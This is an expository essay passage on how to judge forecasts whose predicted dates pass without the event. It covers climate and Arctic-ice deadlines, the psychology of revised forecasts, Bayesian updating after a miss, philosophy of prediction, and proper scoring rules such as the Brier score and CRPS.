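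Some hedgehogs replied that five years was too short. They argued that particular events are hard to predict, but irreversible trends make the long-run shape of the world clear. This is close to the claim that a forecast had the direction right and the date wrong. Tetlock answered that the hedgehogs disagreed about where the world was heading, so only a few of them could be right. His answer is strong for politics, where some experts thought a trend was irreversible and others thought it would pass. It is less convincing for global warming or the shrinking of Arctic ice, because forecasters mostly agreed on the direction and researchers can measure it.

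In another exercise, Tetlock gave some experts detailed scenarios for Canada's future, combining election results, referendums, downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, as they did when he asked the simple question, but they averaged a total of 1.58. The foxes, who were generally better forecasters, were the most susceptible, with a total of 2.09. Each route to an outcome seems more plausible once someone has spelled it out, so a forecaster who spends years explaining how a late event could still happen may come to think it more likely than it is.

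### *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known study of a missed date is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The three psychologists joined her group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They reported that the group had avoided publicity before the date, then became more convinced and began recruiting after the flood failed to come. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. On their account, believers who had given up too much to admit the error relieved the discomfort by persuading others.

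Kelly (2025) disputes almost all of this in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The group had been seeking recruits well before the date. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's most important follower, had sent editors letters about the prophecy, which a magazine printed. The group also planned a book of Martin's teachings. The researchers' own notes describe "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" when five teenagers visited. If members were already recruiting vigorously, a burst of press interviews after the date is weak evidence that the failed prophecy caused them to recruit.

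The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry." When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. It was only after this that Martin wrote the famous message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

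Belief in the prophecy did not last either. The group soon dissolved, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Martin went on channeling messages for decades, but the 24 books of her teachings that later followers compiled contain no defense of the flood prediction. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, and most other members remain unidentified, so there is less evidence about them.

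The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure, and Gulyas doubts that the study's flaws do much damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly and Gulyas can both be right, because Martin gave up the dated prediction, later saying that nobody could know the hour, but kept the wider belief that extraterrestrials were in contact with her. People who drop a climate forecast's date and keep its direction do the same, but they can check the direction against thermometers and satellites, while Martin had no comparable way to check her belief.

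The evidence from other groups is mixed. Kelly cites studies in which failed dates caused a Baha'i group to shrink and Jehovah's Witnesses to recruit fewer people, although the Witnesses have survived several such dates. He also argues that the literature exaggerates how often groups survive, because surviving groups are easier to find. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of survival. By Kelly's account, two of those groups broke up immediately, another lost many members, and nobody can verify the fate of a fourth. The critics' lists of failed forecasts have a similar bias.

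### How people read a revised forecast

Psychologists have found that when an expert revises a forecast, people expect it to move again in the same direction. They call this the trend effect. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that the effect persisted when people considered the forecast more deliberately.

In an earlier experiment, a single revision was enough to produce the effect. Sixty-two students in Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist who had estimated how far the sea would rise by 2100. Half were told that she had raised her estimate from 20 to 40 centimeters, and half that she had lowered it from 60 to 40. When asked what she would estimate in ten years, the first group answered 50 centimeters on average and the second 37. Across this question and a similar one about temperature, only 16 percent of answers kept her latest figure.

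The latest figure is usually the best guess of the next one. If the scientist expected to raise her estimate again, she should have raised it already. The one good reason to expect more movement is that real experts change their minds too slowly, as Tetlock's did. If listeners had continued the trend only to correct for that, they should have stopped when the forecast came from a computer. In a second experiment, with 243 Americans, 73 percent continued the trend when the forecaster was a scientist and 68 percent when it was a computer model, a difference small enough to be chance.

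The effect also changes how dangerous people think a situation is. Norwegian students considered three mountains that all had a moderate landslide risk. By about two to one, they thought residents would be more worried where the risk had risen from low than where it had fallen from high.

None of these experiments involved a date that had passed. If the effect carries over, people who hear an expected date slip from 2013 to 2016 will expect it to slip again, and may stop taking the forecast seriously. People could also make the opposite mistake. After the record ice losses of 2007 and 2012, some scientists moved their dates for an ice-free Arctic summer decades earlier. Listeners who extrapolated from that change would have expected even earlier dates, just as the ice loss was slowing.

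### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A forecaster could avoid many of these problems by giving a range from the start. Yet many of the forecasters in Rode and Fischbeck's collection left uncertainty out, perhaps because they feared the public would trust an uncertain expert less. Experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust have had mixed results.

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Some read only the most likely figure, while others also read a worst case, or both a best and a worst case. Giving both ends of the range increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of the message, but giving only the worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the text added that storm surges made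 the full effects impossible to predict. In two experiments, Joslyn and LeClerc (2016), in *Climate Projections and Uncertainty Communication*, found that people trusted climate projections more when they came with uncertainty estimates.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that giving a numerical range reduced trust slightly, and stating in words that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website, using statistics on subjects such as unemployment and global warming.

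Differences in subject matter may explain part of the conflict. People know that nobody can see the future, so they may find a range around a forecast honest but take a range around last month's unemployment figure as a failure to count properly. The studies do agree that people accept a range with two definite ends more readily than a vague admission of uncertainty. A forecaster who gives 2030 to 2050 for an ice-free summer should therefore lose little trust at first, and may gain some. These experiments measured trust when people first read the forecast, so they cannot show whether the range would protect the forecaster's reputation in 2051.

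### False alarms

Weather warnings offer better evidence of what happens after a forecast fails, because they fail often. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for factors such as tornado strength, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. This suggests that people who have heard too many false alarms stop taking shelter, although the study did not observe what people did.

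Surveys that tried to fill that gap have produced conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the Southeast, found no such link. In both studies, people's impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real rate in their county. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the cry-wolf story, in which people keep a rough count of failed warnings and trust warnings less as the count rises. Either people in the 2015 study responded to false alarms without being able to report how many there had been, or something else about the counties with more false alarms affected how people behaved.

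A laboratory experiment can separate these possibilities, though it is less realistic. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide repeatedly whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. More false alarms reduced trust in the advice and compliance with it, but only modestly. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. People told that the chance of freezing was 30 percent had little reason to feel misled when it didn't freeze.

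These results are weak evidence about how people react to climate forecasts. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and people in some counties hear several a year, so they have many chances to learn from experience. The date in a forecast of an ice-free Arctic passes only once, years after most people heard the forecast. They may never learn that it failed, and most who do will hear about it from someone using the failure to make an argument.

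### The dispute over deadlines

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. Headline writers and campaigners turned the early end of that range into a deadline, saying the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. Maslowski's "lower bound" for Arctic ice underwent much the same change when it reached the public.

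Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, traced how a temperature limit became a deadline. Governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" climate change and over time expressed the danger as a temperature limit. Researchers converted the limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit before passing it. Dividing the budget by current annual emissions gave the number of years left, which websites displayed on countdown clocks. Each step made the problem easier to grasp, but the last one suggested sudden damage on a particular date, whereas the damage from warming is more likely to be gradual and intermittent.

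Asayama and colleagues feared that if the date passed without the expected disaster, people would become cynical and trust climate science less. They also thought deadlines would encourage politicians to look for ways to delay emissions cuts. A government could redefine success to let temperatures exceed the limit temporarily before coming back down. It could also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide kept accumulating. They expected the message to appeal mainly to people already worried and to alienate others.

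Asayama and colleagues did not test these arguments about what might happen. Some research on tornado warnings supports the cry-wolf argument, but the findings are divided and concern a very different kind of warning. The physical date is not obviously wrong, either. At the rate of warming that Forster and colleagues measured, human-caused warming would reach 1.5°C in about 2030, the early end of the IPCC's range. If it does, the forecast will have been good, but anyone who expected a catastrophe that year will still see the deadline as a false alarm.

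Defenders of deadlines reply that they get people to act. Asayama and colleagues concede that a deadline may add urgency and point to the youth climate movement, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that deadlines are "ineffectual." The economist Gernot Wagner (2019), in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right." The school strikes are weaker evidence for the defenders' claim than they appear, because Greta Thunberg began hers in August 2018, two months before the IPCC's report. The deadline may have helped the movement grow, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what would have happened without it.

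A deadline that motivates people may stop doing so once it passes. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to get on track. They warned that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the 2015 Paris Agreement's temperature goals would "become almost unattainable." Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" when the three years ended. Anyone who took the 2017 warning literally had reason to give up on the goals. Campaigners who wanted people to keep trying had to set a new date and explain why people should take it more seriously than the last.

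## What a missed date says about whether the event will come

When a forecast date passes and a new one replaces it, readers must decide how much the miss should change their belief that the event will happen. They can calculate this if the original forecast was an arrival-time distribution, which gives a probability for each possible date and for the event never happening.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. List the possibilities and give each a starting probability. Multiply each one by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent again. With only two possibilities, a shorter version works:

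new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true)

If the evidence is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

### A forecast that leaves room for delay

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that an event will never happen and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the next 40 years, at 2 percent a year. If 16 years pass without the event, the 32 percent assigned to those years is ruled out. That leaves 48 percent for the later years and 20 percent for "never," or 68 percent in total. The probability that the event will ever happen is now 48 divided by 68, or about 71 percent, down from 80.

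Although the event is now less likely to come at all, the chance that it will come within the next ten years has risen from 20 percent at the start to 29 percent (20 divided by 68).

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, described the same pattern in the search for a lost letter. There is an 80 percent chance that the letter is in a desk, where it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has dropped to 33 percent, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10 percent to 33. With *n* drawers, a starting probability *L* that the letter is in the desk, and *i* drawers already searched, the two "hope functions" are

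long-term hope = *L* × (*n* − *i*) ÷ (*n* − *i* × *L*)

short-term hope = *L* ÷ (*n* − *i* × *L*)

For the forecast above, *n* is 40 years, *L* is 0.8 and *i* is 16. Long-term hope is 71 percent, and short-term hope, the chance for the coming year, is 2.9 percent, up from 2 percent originally.

Falk and her coauthors also made the answer easier to see by adding two locked drawers to represent "somewhere else." The 40-year forecast becomes a desk with 40 unlocked drawers, one for each year, and ten locked ones for "never." After sixteen empty drawers, 34 remain and 24 of them are unlocked, so the chance that the event will still come within the 40 years is 71 percent.

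Of 61 students who tried the original desk problem or a similar one about waiting for a bus, only 12 saw that long-term hope falls while short-term hope rises. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80 percent, no matter how many drawers were empty. Others subtracted ten points per drawer, which leaves 10 percent after seven drawers when the right answer is 33. People may make the same mistakes after a missed date, with defenders of the forecast not lowering their estimate that the event will come and critics lowering theirs too much.

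In one case, when *L* is 1, the wait gives no evidence about whether the event will come, and long-term hope stays at 100 percent until the last drawer. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes, who smashes one plaster bust after another, certain that one of them contains a pearl. A forecaster who gives "never" zero probability is in the same position, and each year without the event can change only the forecast date.

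### A confident date

A forecaster might give a 90 percent chance that the event will come within ten years, a 5 percent chance that it will come later and a 5 percent chance that it never will. If ten years pass without the event, only the last two possibilities remain, and they are equally likely. The probability that the event will ever come falls from 95 percent to 50 percent.

This loss is much larger than in the first example, although the wait was shorter, because the wait was less expected. The first forecaster had allowed a 68 percent chance that nothing would happen in sixteen years, while the second had allowed only a 10 percent chance that nothing would happen in ten. The chance of the event in the next ten years also falls, from 90 percent when the forecast was made to at most 50 percent now.

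Missing a confident date therefore casts doubt on the forecast's direction too. The 5 percent for "never" includes some probability that the forecaster has the direction wrong. If that share was 2.5 percent before the miss, a reader with no other information should raise it to 25 percent afterward.

The result depends heavily on how the forecaster divided the last 10 percent. With 9 percent for "later" and 1 percent for "never," the forecaster would still give the event a 90 percent chance after the miss. A forecaster who is sure of the direction but unsure of the date can keep a missed date from discrediting the direction by giving those figures in advance. If the forecaster gives only a date, nobody can check a later claim that only the timing was in doubt.

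The miss should also reduce trust in the forecaster's method. Suppose a listener thought the forecaster was equally likely to have a sound method or to be guessing. A decade without the event had a 10 percent chance if the method was sound and an 80 percent chance if the forecaster was guessing. After the miss, the probability that the method is sound drops from 50 percent to about 11 percent. The listener then has little reason to rely on the forecaster's figures for "later" and "never" either.

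A forecaster who misses such a date and then announces another with the same confidence is claiming to be 95 percent sure again. To get from 50 percent back to 95, the forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. The forecasters in Rode and Fischbeck's collection, whose predicted dates stayed about twenty years away on average for half a century, would have needed such evidence each time a confident date passed.

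### Measurements taken along the way

The only evidence considered so far is that the event did not happen by the forecast date. For most environmental forecasts, scientists also measure the quantity that is supposed to be changing, and those measurements can restore some of the lost confidence that the event will come.

How much confidence the measurements restore depends on why the event might never come. The forecast direction may be wrong, or the change may be real but level off before it reaches the threshold. Suppose the second forecaster split the 5 percent for "never" equally between these two possibilities. Suppose also that measurements over the decade had a 90 percent chance of showing continued change if the direction was right and a 10 percent chance if it was wrong, and that they did show continued change.

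| | At the start | After ten empty years | After measurements show continued change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event comes within ten years | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| The event comes later | 5% | 50% | 64% |
| The change levels off too soon | 2.5% | 25% | 32% |
| The direction is wrong | 2.5% | 25% | 4% |

When the trend continues after a missed date, belief in the direction recovers almost completely, from 75 percent to 96. Belief in the event recovers only from 50 percent to 64, because the trend is just as likely to continue for now if the change will level off before the event as it is if the event will come. Telling a late event from one that will never quite happen takes evidence about the rate of change or the physics of the last stretch, such as the high, shaded ice in Montana that outlasted its forecast. Pointing to the trend is therefore usually a defense of the direction that leaves the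 event in doubt.

The measurements must also be able to lower belief in the forecast direction. If they had shown no continued change, the same figures would have cut that belief from 75 percent to 25 percent.

Critics can fairly object that confidence in the direction now comes from the measured trend rather than the old forecast. They are mostly right. The measurements multiply the odds in favor of the predicted direction by nine, which would bring someone who never heard the forecast and had no opinion about the direction from 50 percent to 90. Even after the missed date, the forecast still multiplies those odds by three, so someone who did hear it ends at 96 percent.

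Even that factor of three is justified only if the forecaster had independent reasons for the forecast. Maslowski got his date for the Arctic by extending a decline already in the record, so treating both the record and his forecast as evidence of the decline counts much of the same evidence twice.

### Does it matter that the forecast came first?

Defenders reply that a forecaster who commits in advance takes a risk, whereas anyone can draw a line through the data afterward. Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century. They call a result a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was built, and an accommodation if the theorist already had it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) gave the name "predictivist thesis" to the view that evidence supports a theory less strongly if it was already known when the theory was proposed.

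The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar." John Maynard Keynes later argued that prediction seems special because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that ground adds the weight. On his account, a theory that was only a guess gains no support from coming before the data.

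Maher's best-known argument on the other side compares two people who predict the last of 100 coin tosses. One watches the first 99, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. The other writes down all 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in about 600 billion billion billion, so the second person very probably has a method that works.

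Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. The advantage then nearly disappears, because the person who watched the tosses can continue the pattern just as well. Similarly, the decline of Arctic sea ice was already visible in 2008, so forecasting more of it showed little insight. But in 1970 the recent temperature record seemed to point toward cooling, so the modelers who forecast warming must have been relying on something else.

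Another reason to prefer predictions is statistical. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober point out that data contain noise, and that a theorist who builds a theory to match known data may match the noise too, which they call overfitting. A theorist who had not seen the data could not have overfitted them. The S-shaped curves that Schweiger and colleagues fitted to simulated Arctic ice diverged because of overfitting.

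Fitting known data is not always suspect, though. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of averaging a class's exam scores. The average comes entirely from the scores, but they support it as strongly as any evidence could, because a wrong average would not match them. Similarly, the satellite record is excellent evidence for the rate at which Arctic ice has declined since 1979. It is much weaker evidence for the year the ice would disappear if that trend were extended to zero, because the record doesn't cover the years in which the trend would have to continue.

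John Worrall's account of the difference fits missed dates well. Many theories combine a core idea with adjustable numbers that theorists set from data. Data used to set such a number support the finished theory only if the core already has independent support. A forecaster whose 2013 date was wrong can lower the assumed rate of ice loss until the forecast matches the ice that remains, but that match is no evidence that the ice will disappear. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first.

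Keynes and Worrall seem to be right on this point, but it still helps outsiders to know whether a forecast came before the evidence. Someone who can inspect a forecaster's model, data and reasoning can see whether they were adjusted to fit. Most people who cite an old forecast can't do that, and an early date on the document at least rules out some kinds of adjustment. For climate models, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steele and Werndl argue that predictions have no special standing, while Frisch defends a weak version of the claim that they do.

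Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted an already known result, and quote the view that this is like fabricating data. Someone who recasts a forecast with a failed date as a successful forecast of the direction may be doing a milder version of the same thing, unless the original wording supports that reading.

### What a correct direction is worth

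A forecast of direction has only two main outcomes, up or down, so a correct one can't prove much. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this point about his own field in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). Psychologists often predicted only that one group would score higher than another. With enough data almost any two groups differ, so even a worthless theory gets the direction right about half the time. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school students, 91 percent of the pairs among 45 miscellaneous facts, such as birth order and interest in woodworking, had a statistically significant relationship.

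Bayes' rule shows how much credit a correct direction can earn. Suppose a quantity was certain to rise under one theory and had a 50 percent chance of rising under its rival. If the quantity rises, the odds on the theory double, because the rise was twice as likely under that theory. Someone who began with 50 percent confidence in the theory should now have 67 percent. Doubling the odds is the most a correct direction can do against a rival of this kind, and a less certain forecast raises them less.

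A correct direction earns more credit if the rival view implied the opposite. If that view put the chance of a rise at only 10 percent, the odds multiply by ten, and a probability of 50 percent rises to 91 percent. This is why the warming forecasts of around 1970 deserve more credit than later ones. If the rival view is that a well-known trend has a 95 percent chance of continuing, a correct direction multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

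A correct rate is usually stronger evidence for a theory than a correct direction. For example, a forecaster might give an 80 percent chance to one tenth of the range of plausible warming rates, while the rival view treats all rates in the range as equally likely. If the actual rate falls in that tenth, the odds on the forecaster's theory multiply by eight (80/10). If it falls elsewhere, they shrink to less than a quarter of what they were (20/90). A hit raises the odds this much because the forecaster risked a large drop by choosing a narrow range. A forecast with a range as wide as everyone else's would not raise the odds.

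Meehl did not think a near miss should count as a plain failure. *Appraising and Amending Theories (2025)*, a summary of his 1990 article, explains his proposal to compare an error with the range of values that seemed possible beforehand. By McKitrick's figures, Hansen's Scenario B projected 0.28°C of warming per decade, and the observed rate was 0.20°C. If someone in 1988 had thought that anything from 0.2°C of cooling to 0.6°C of warming per decade was possible, the error was a tenth of that range. The projection was 40% too high but still far more informative than a forecast of "warmer."

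Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, agreed that a single directional prediction supports a theory only feebly and defended the use of several together. Five correct, independent predictions, each with an even chance of coming true under the rival view, would multiply the odds in the theory's favor by 32. In practice, though, the predictions are seldom independent. Less sea ice, smaller glaciers and higher seas are all expected in a warmer world, whatever is warming it, so all three together are little more evidence about the cause than any one alone.

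A forecast can get the direction right even if the theory behind it is wrong. In her *Response to Ben Recht's post (2024)*, Mayo argues that ruling out chance shows only that an effect is real, and that a theory that would explain it needs further testing. A forecaster who expected a brighter sun, rather than greenhouse gases, to heat the planet would also have been right that it would get warmer. To tell the two theories apart, scientists need a result on which the theories differ. Greenhouse gases should cool the stratosphere while they warm the surface, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. The stratosphere has cooled, as the greenhouse theory predicts.

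### When "just late" is a fair repair

Tetlock found that experts favor the off-on-timing defense when their forecasts fail, but that does not make it wrong. Karl Popper (1962), in the lecture *Science*, gave the best-known account of what makes such a defense suspect. He held that a scientific theory rules out certain events, and that only predictions that could have failed can support it. A theory's admirers can always save it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting what it meant, but he argued that this lowers or destroys its scientific standing.

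Popper's example was Marxism. Some of its early predictions about the coming social revolution were testable and turned out to be false, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper compared this to the soothsayer's trick of predicting things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail. "The ice will go eventually" has the same weakness, because no delay, however long, can contradict it. "The ice will go about ten years late, because emissions grew more slowly than assumed" would be wrong if emissions had not grown more slowly, or if the ten years passed and the ice was still there.

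The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, thought Popper's standard was too strict for real science. Scientists do not drop a good theory whenever a fact contradicts it. If they did, they would have abandoned Newton's. Lakatos distinguished the "hard core" of a research program from a "protective belt" of further assumptions that scientists may change. For a climate projection, the core is that greenhouse gases warm the planet. The belt includes the emissions path, the rate at which the ocean absorbs heat, and the size of natural swings. Predicting a date requires the core and the belt together, so a missed date shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

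Lakatos judged the repairs by whether they led to new predictions that came true, as they do in a progressive program. In a degenerating program, theorists make up explanations after each failure without predicting anything new. His favorite success was Halley's comet, which he said returned exactly when Edmond Halley had calculated. In fact, Halley expected the comet around the end of 1758. In November of that year, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay its closest approach to the sun until about mid-April 1759. The closest approach came on March 13. The true history illustrates Lakatos's point better than his own version, because Clairaut explained the delay before it was over, using the same law of gravity that Halley had relied on, and gave a new date that could have been badly wrong.

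Some repairs of environmental forecasts meet this standard, such as replacing Hansen's assumed forcing with the actual forcing. That change leaves his physics alone, uses figures that other scientists measured, and yields a number, warming per unit of forcing, that could have come out wrong. Wadhams's later, looser definition of an ice-free Arctic fails the standard because it made the forecast easier to fulfill without explaining why the ice had lasted.

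How much a missed date should count against a forecast also depends on the forecaster's record. Meehl thought a theory deserves a defense if it has "money in the bank," meaning correct predictions that would have been strange coincidences if the theory were false. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, he also warns against gerrymandering, which here would mean blaming natural variability when forecasts fail but ignoring it when they succeed.

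Mayo's requirement is perhaps the easiest to apply. Mayo (2024) holds that there is evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is." The absence of an ice-free summer so far does not test the claim that one will come sooner or later. Thirty years of measurements do test whether the ice is declining, because they would probably have shown no decline if there were none.

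A test can be informative when a forecast succeeds and nearly useless when it fails. In 1919, astronomers used an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Mayo argues in *Heads I win, tails you lose?* that if they had seen no bending, they could rightly have blamed the difficulty of detecting it. The same can be true of dates. Suppose a theory gives a 10 percent chance that an event will come in a particular year, and the rival view gives 2 percent. If the event comes that year, the odds on the theory multiply by five. If it doesn't, they fall by only about 8 percent. But forecasters can excuse a miss this way only if they said beforehand that the event was unlikely to come that year.

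### Tests a reader can apply

Before accepting that a forecast was right about the direction and merely early, a reader can check four things.

If the forecaster explained in advance what would cause the change, a correct direction is some evidence that the explanation is right. Hansen published a physical model, but nobody had calculated the 2035 date for the Himalayan glaciers.

The forecaster can blame a missed date on the forecast's stated condition only if that condition didn't hold. If emissions took a different path from the one assumed, the reader should ask what date the same model gives with the actual emissions.

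To judge whether an event is merely late, a reader can work out how fast the quantity has changed since the forecast was made, then divide the remaining distance to the threshold by that rate. Earlier change does not count, because the forecaster already knew about it. If the answer is another ten years, "late" is a reasonable description. At the recent rate, September ice in the Arctic would take about a century to reach the threshold, so a defender of the 2013 date needs a good reason to expect the loss to speed up again. Climate models provide such a reason, but Maslowski's extrapolation did not.

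The final question is what result would count against the forecast's direction, and by when. Popper insisted that people agree on this before they look at the evidence. For the Arctic, a defender of the forecast could name September ice still holding steady in 2034. A defender who can't name any such result may still turn out to be right, but no longer gives others a reason to believe the forecast.

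## How to score a forecast that includes a date

Bayes' rule helps readers decide what to believe after a missed date. To grade the forecaster, they need a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probabilities and the outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if stating the probabilities they believe gives forecasters the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

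An improper scoring rule can look reasonable and still reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening by 2040. The penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Stating 70 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.42, from a 70 percent chance of a penalty of 0.3 and a 30 percent chance of a penalty of 0.7. Stating 100 percent gives an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain. If the penalty is instead the square of the gap, stating 70 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and stating 100 percent still gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by stating what they believe.

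The squared version is the Brier score, a common choice for questions of the form "will it happen by this date?":

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score because forecasters had been "playing the system," choosing forecasts for the score they would earn. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its scale runs from 0 to 2. Brier warned that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he stated only 0 and 100 percent without the skill to justify it.

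A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, so the real forecasts showed some skill. Gneiting and Raftery add that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both answered the same questions. Otherwise the one who picked easier questions will look better.

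The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. It differs most from the Brier score when forecasters are extremely confident. A forecaster who gave 99 percent to something that did not happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave 99.9 percent gets 0.998, hardly worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The log score also fits with Bayes' rule, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcome shifts the odds between them.

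Both scores have a weakness when the question has a single deadline. If the deadline is 2040, they give the same result whether the event comes in 2041 or 2140. For an arrival-time distribution, statisticians can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which covers every possible deadline:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *o*(*s*))² d*s*

*F*(*s*) is the stated probability that the event will happen by time *s*, and *o*(*s*) is 0 before the event and 1 afterward. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for each deadline, added up over time. It is measured in years, and lower is better.

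If a forecaster gives a single date, the CRPS is the timing error. Suppose an event happens in year 30. A forecaster who named year 10 scores 20, and one who named year 25 scores 5. A third, who spread the probability evenly over 40 years, scores 5.8. A single date can therefore score better than an even spread if it is close, but much worse if it is far off. The even spread scores no worse than about 13 whenever the event comes within the 40 years.

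### Scoring an event that has not happened yet

Most forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer can't get a final score yet. Statisticians call such cases "right-censored," meaning they know only that the event had not happened when they last looked. They can still score the forecasts on what is known so far. With the log score, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "later than now," which includes "never." Yanagisawa (2023) proved in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* that the log score remains strictly proper when extended to cases like these. With the CRPS, the sum stops at the present because nobody knows the outcomes for later deadlines.

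Suppose one forecaster spreads 80 percent probability evenly over the next 40 years and gives 20 percent to "never," while another spreads 90 percent evenly over the next ten years. If ten years pass without the event, the first had given that outcome 80 percent and the second had given it 10 percent, so their log scores are −0.22 and −2.30. Their CRPS penalties so far are 0.13 years and 2.7 years. These penalties are permanent, so even if the event comes in year 11, the second forecaster keeps the 2.7 years for having given too much probability to every earlier deadline.

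Scoring only the events that have already happened can favor forecasters who predict them too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrated this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where forecasters predict when a river will first reach flood level. They simulated 10,000 products that fail at different times, along with several forecasters whose relative skill they knew in advance. "Hannah" had the most information and used it correctly. "Penny" had the same information but predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21 percent of the products had failed. Scored on those alone, Penny beat Hannah, with an average CRPS of 0.24 months against 0.32. When the team set the cutoff at six months and included the products still working, Hannah came first, with 0.23 against 0.28.

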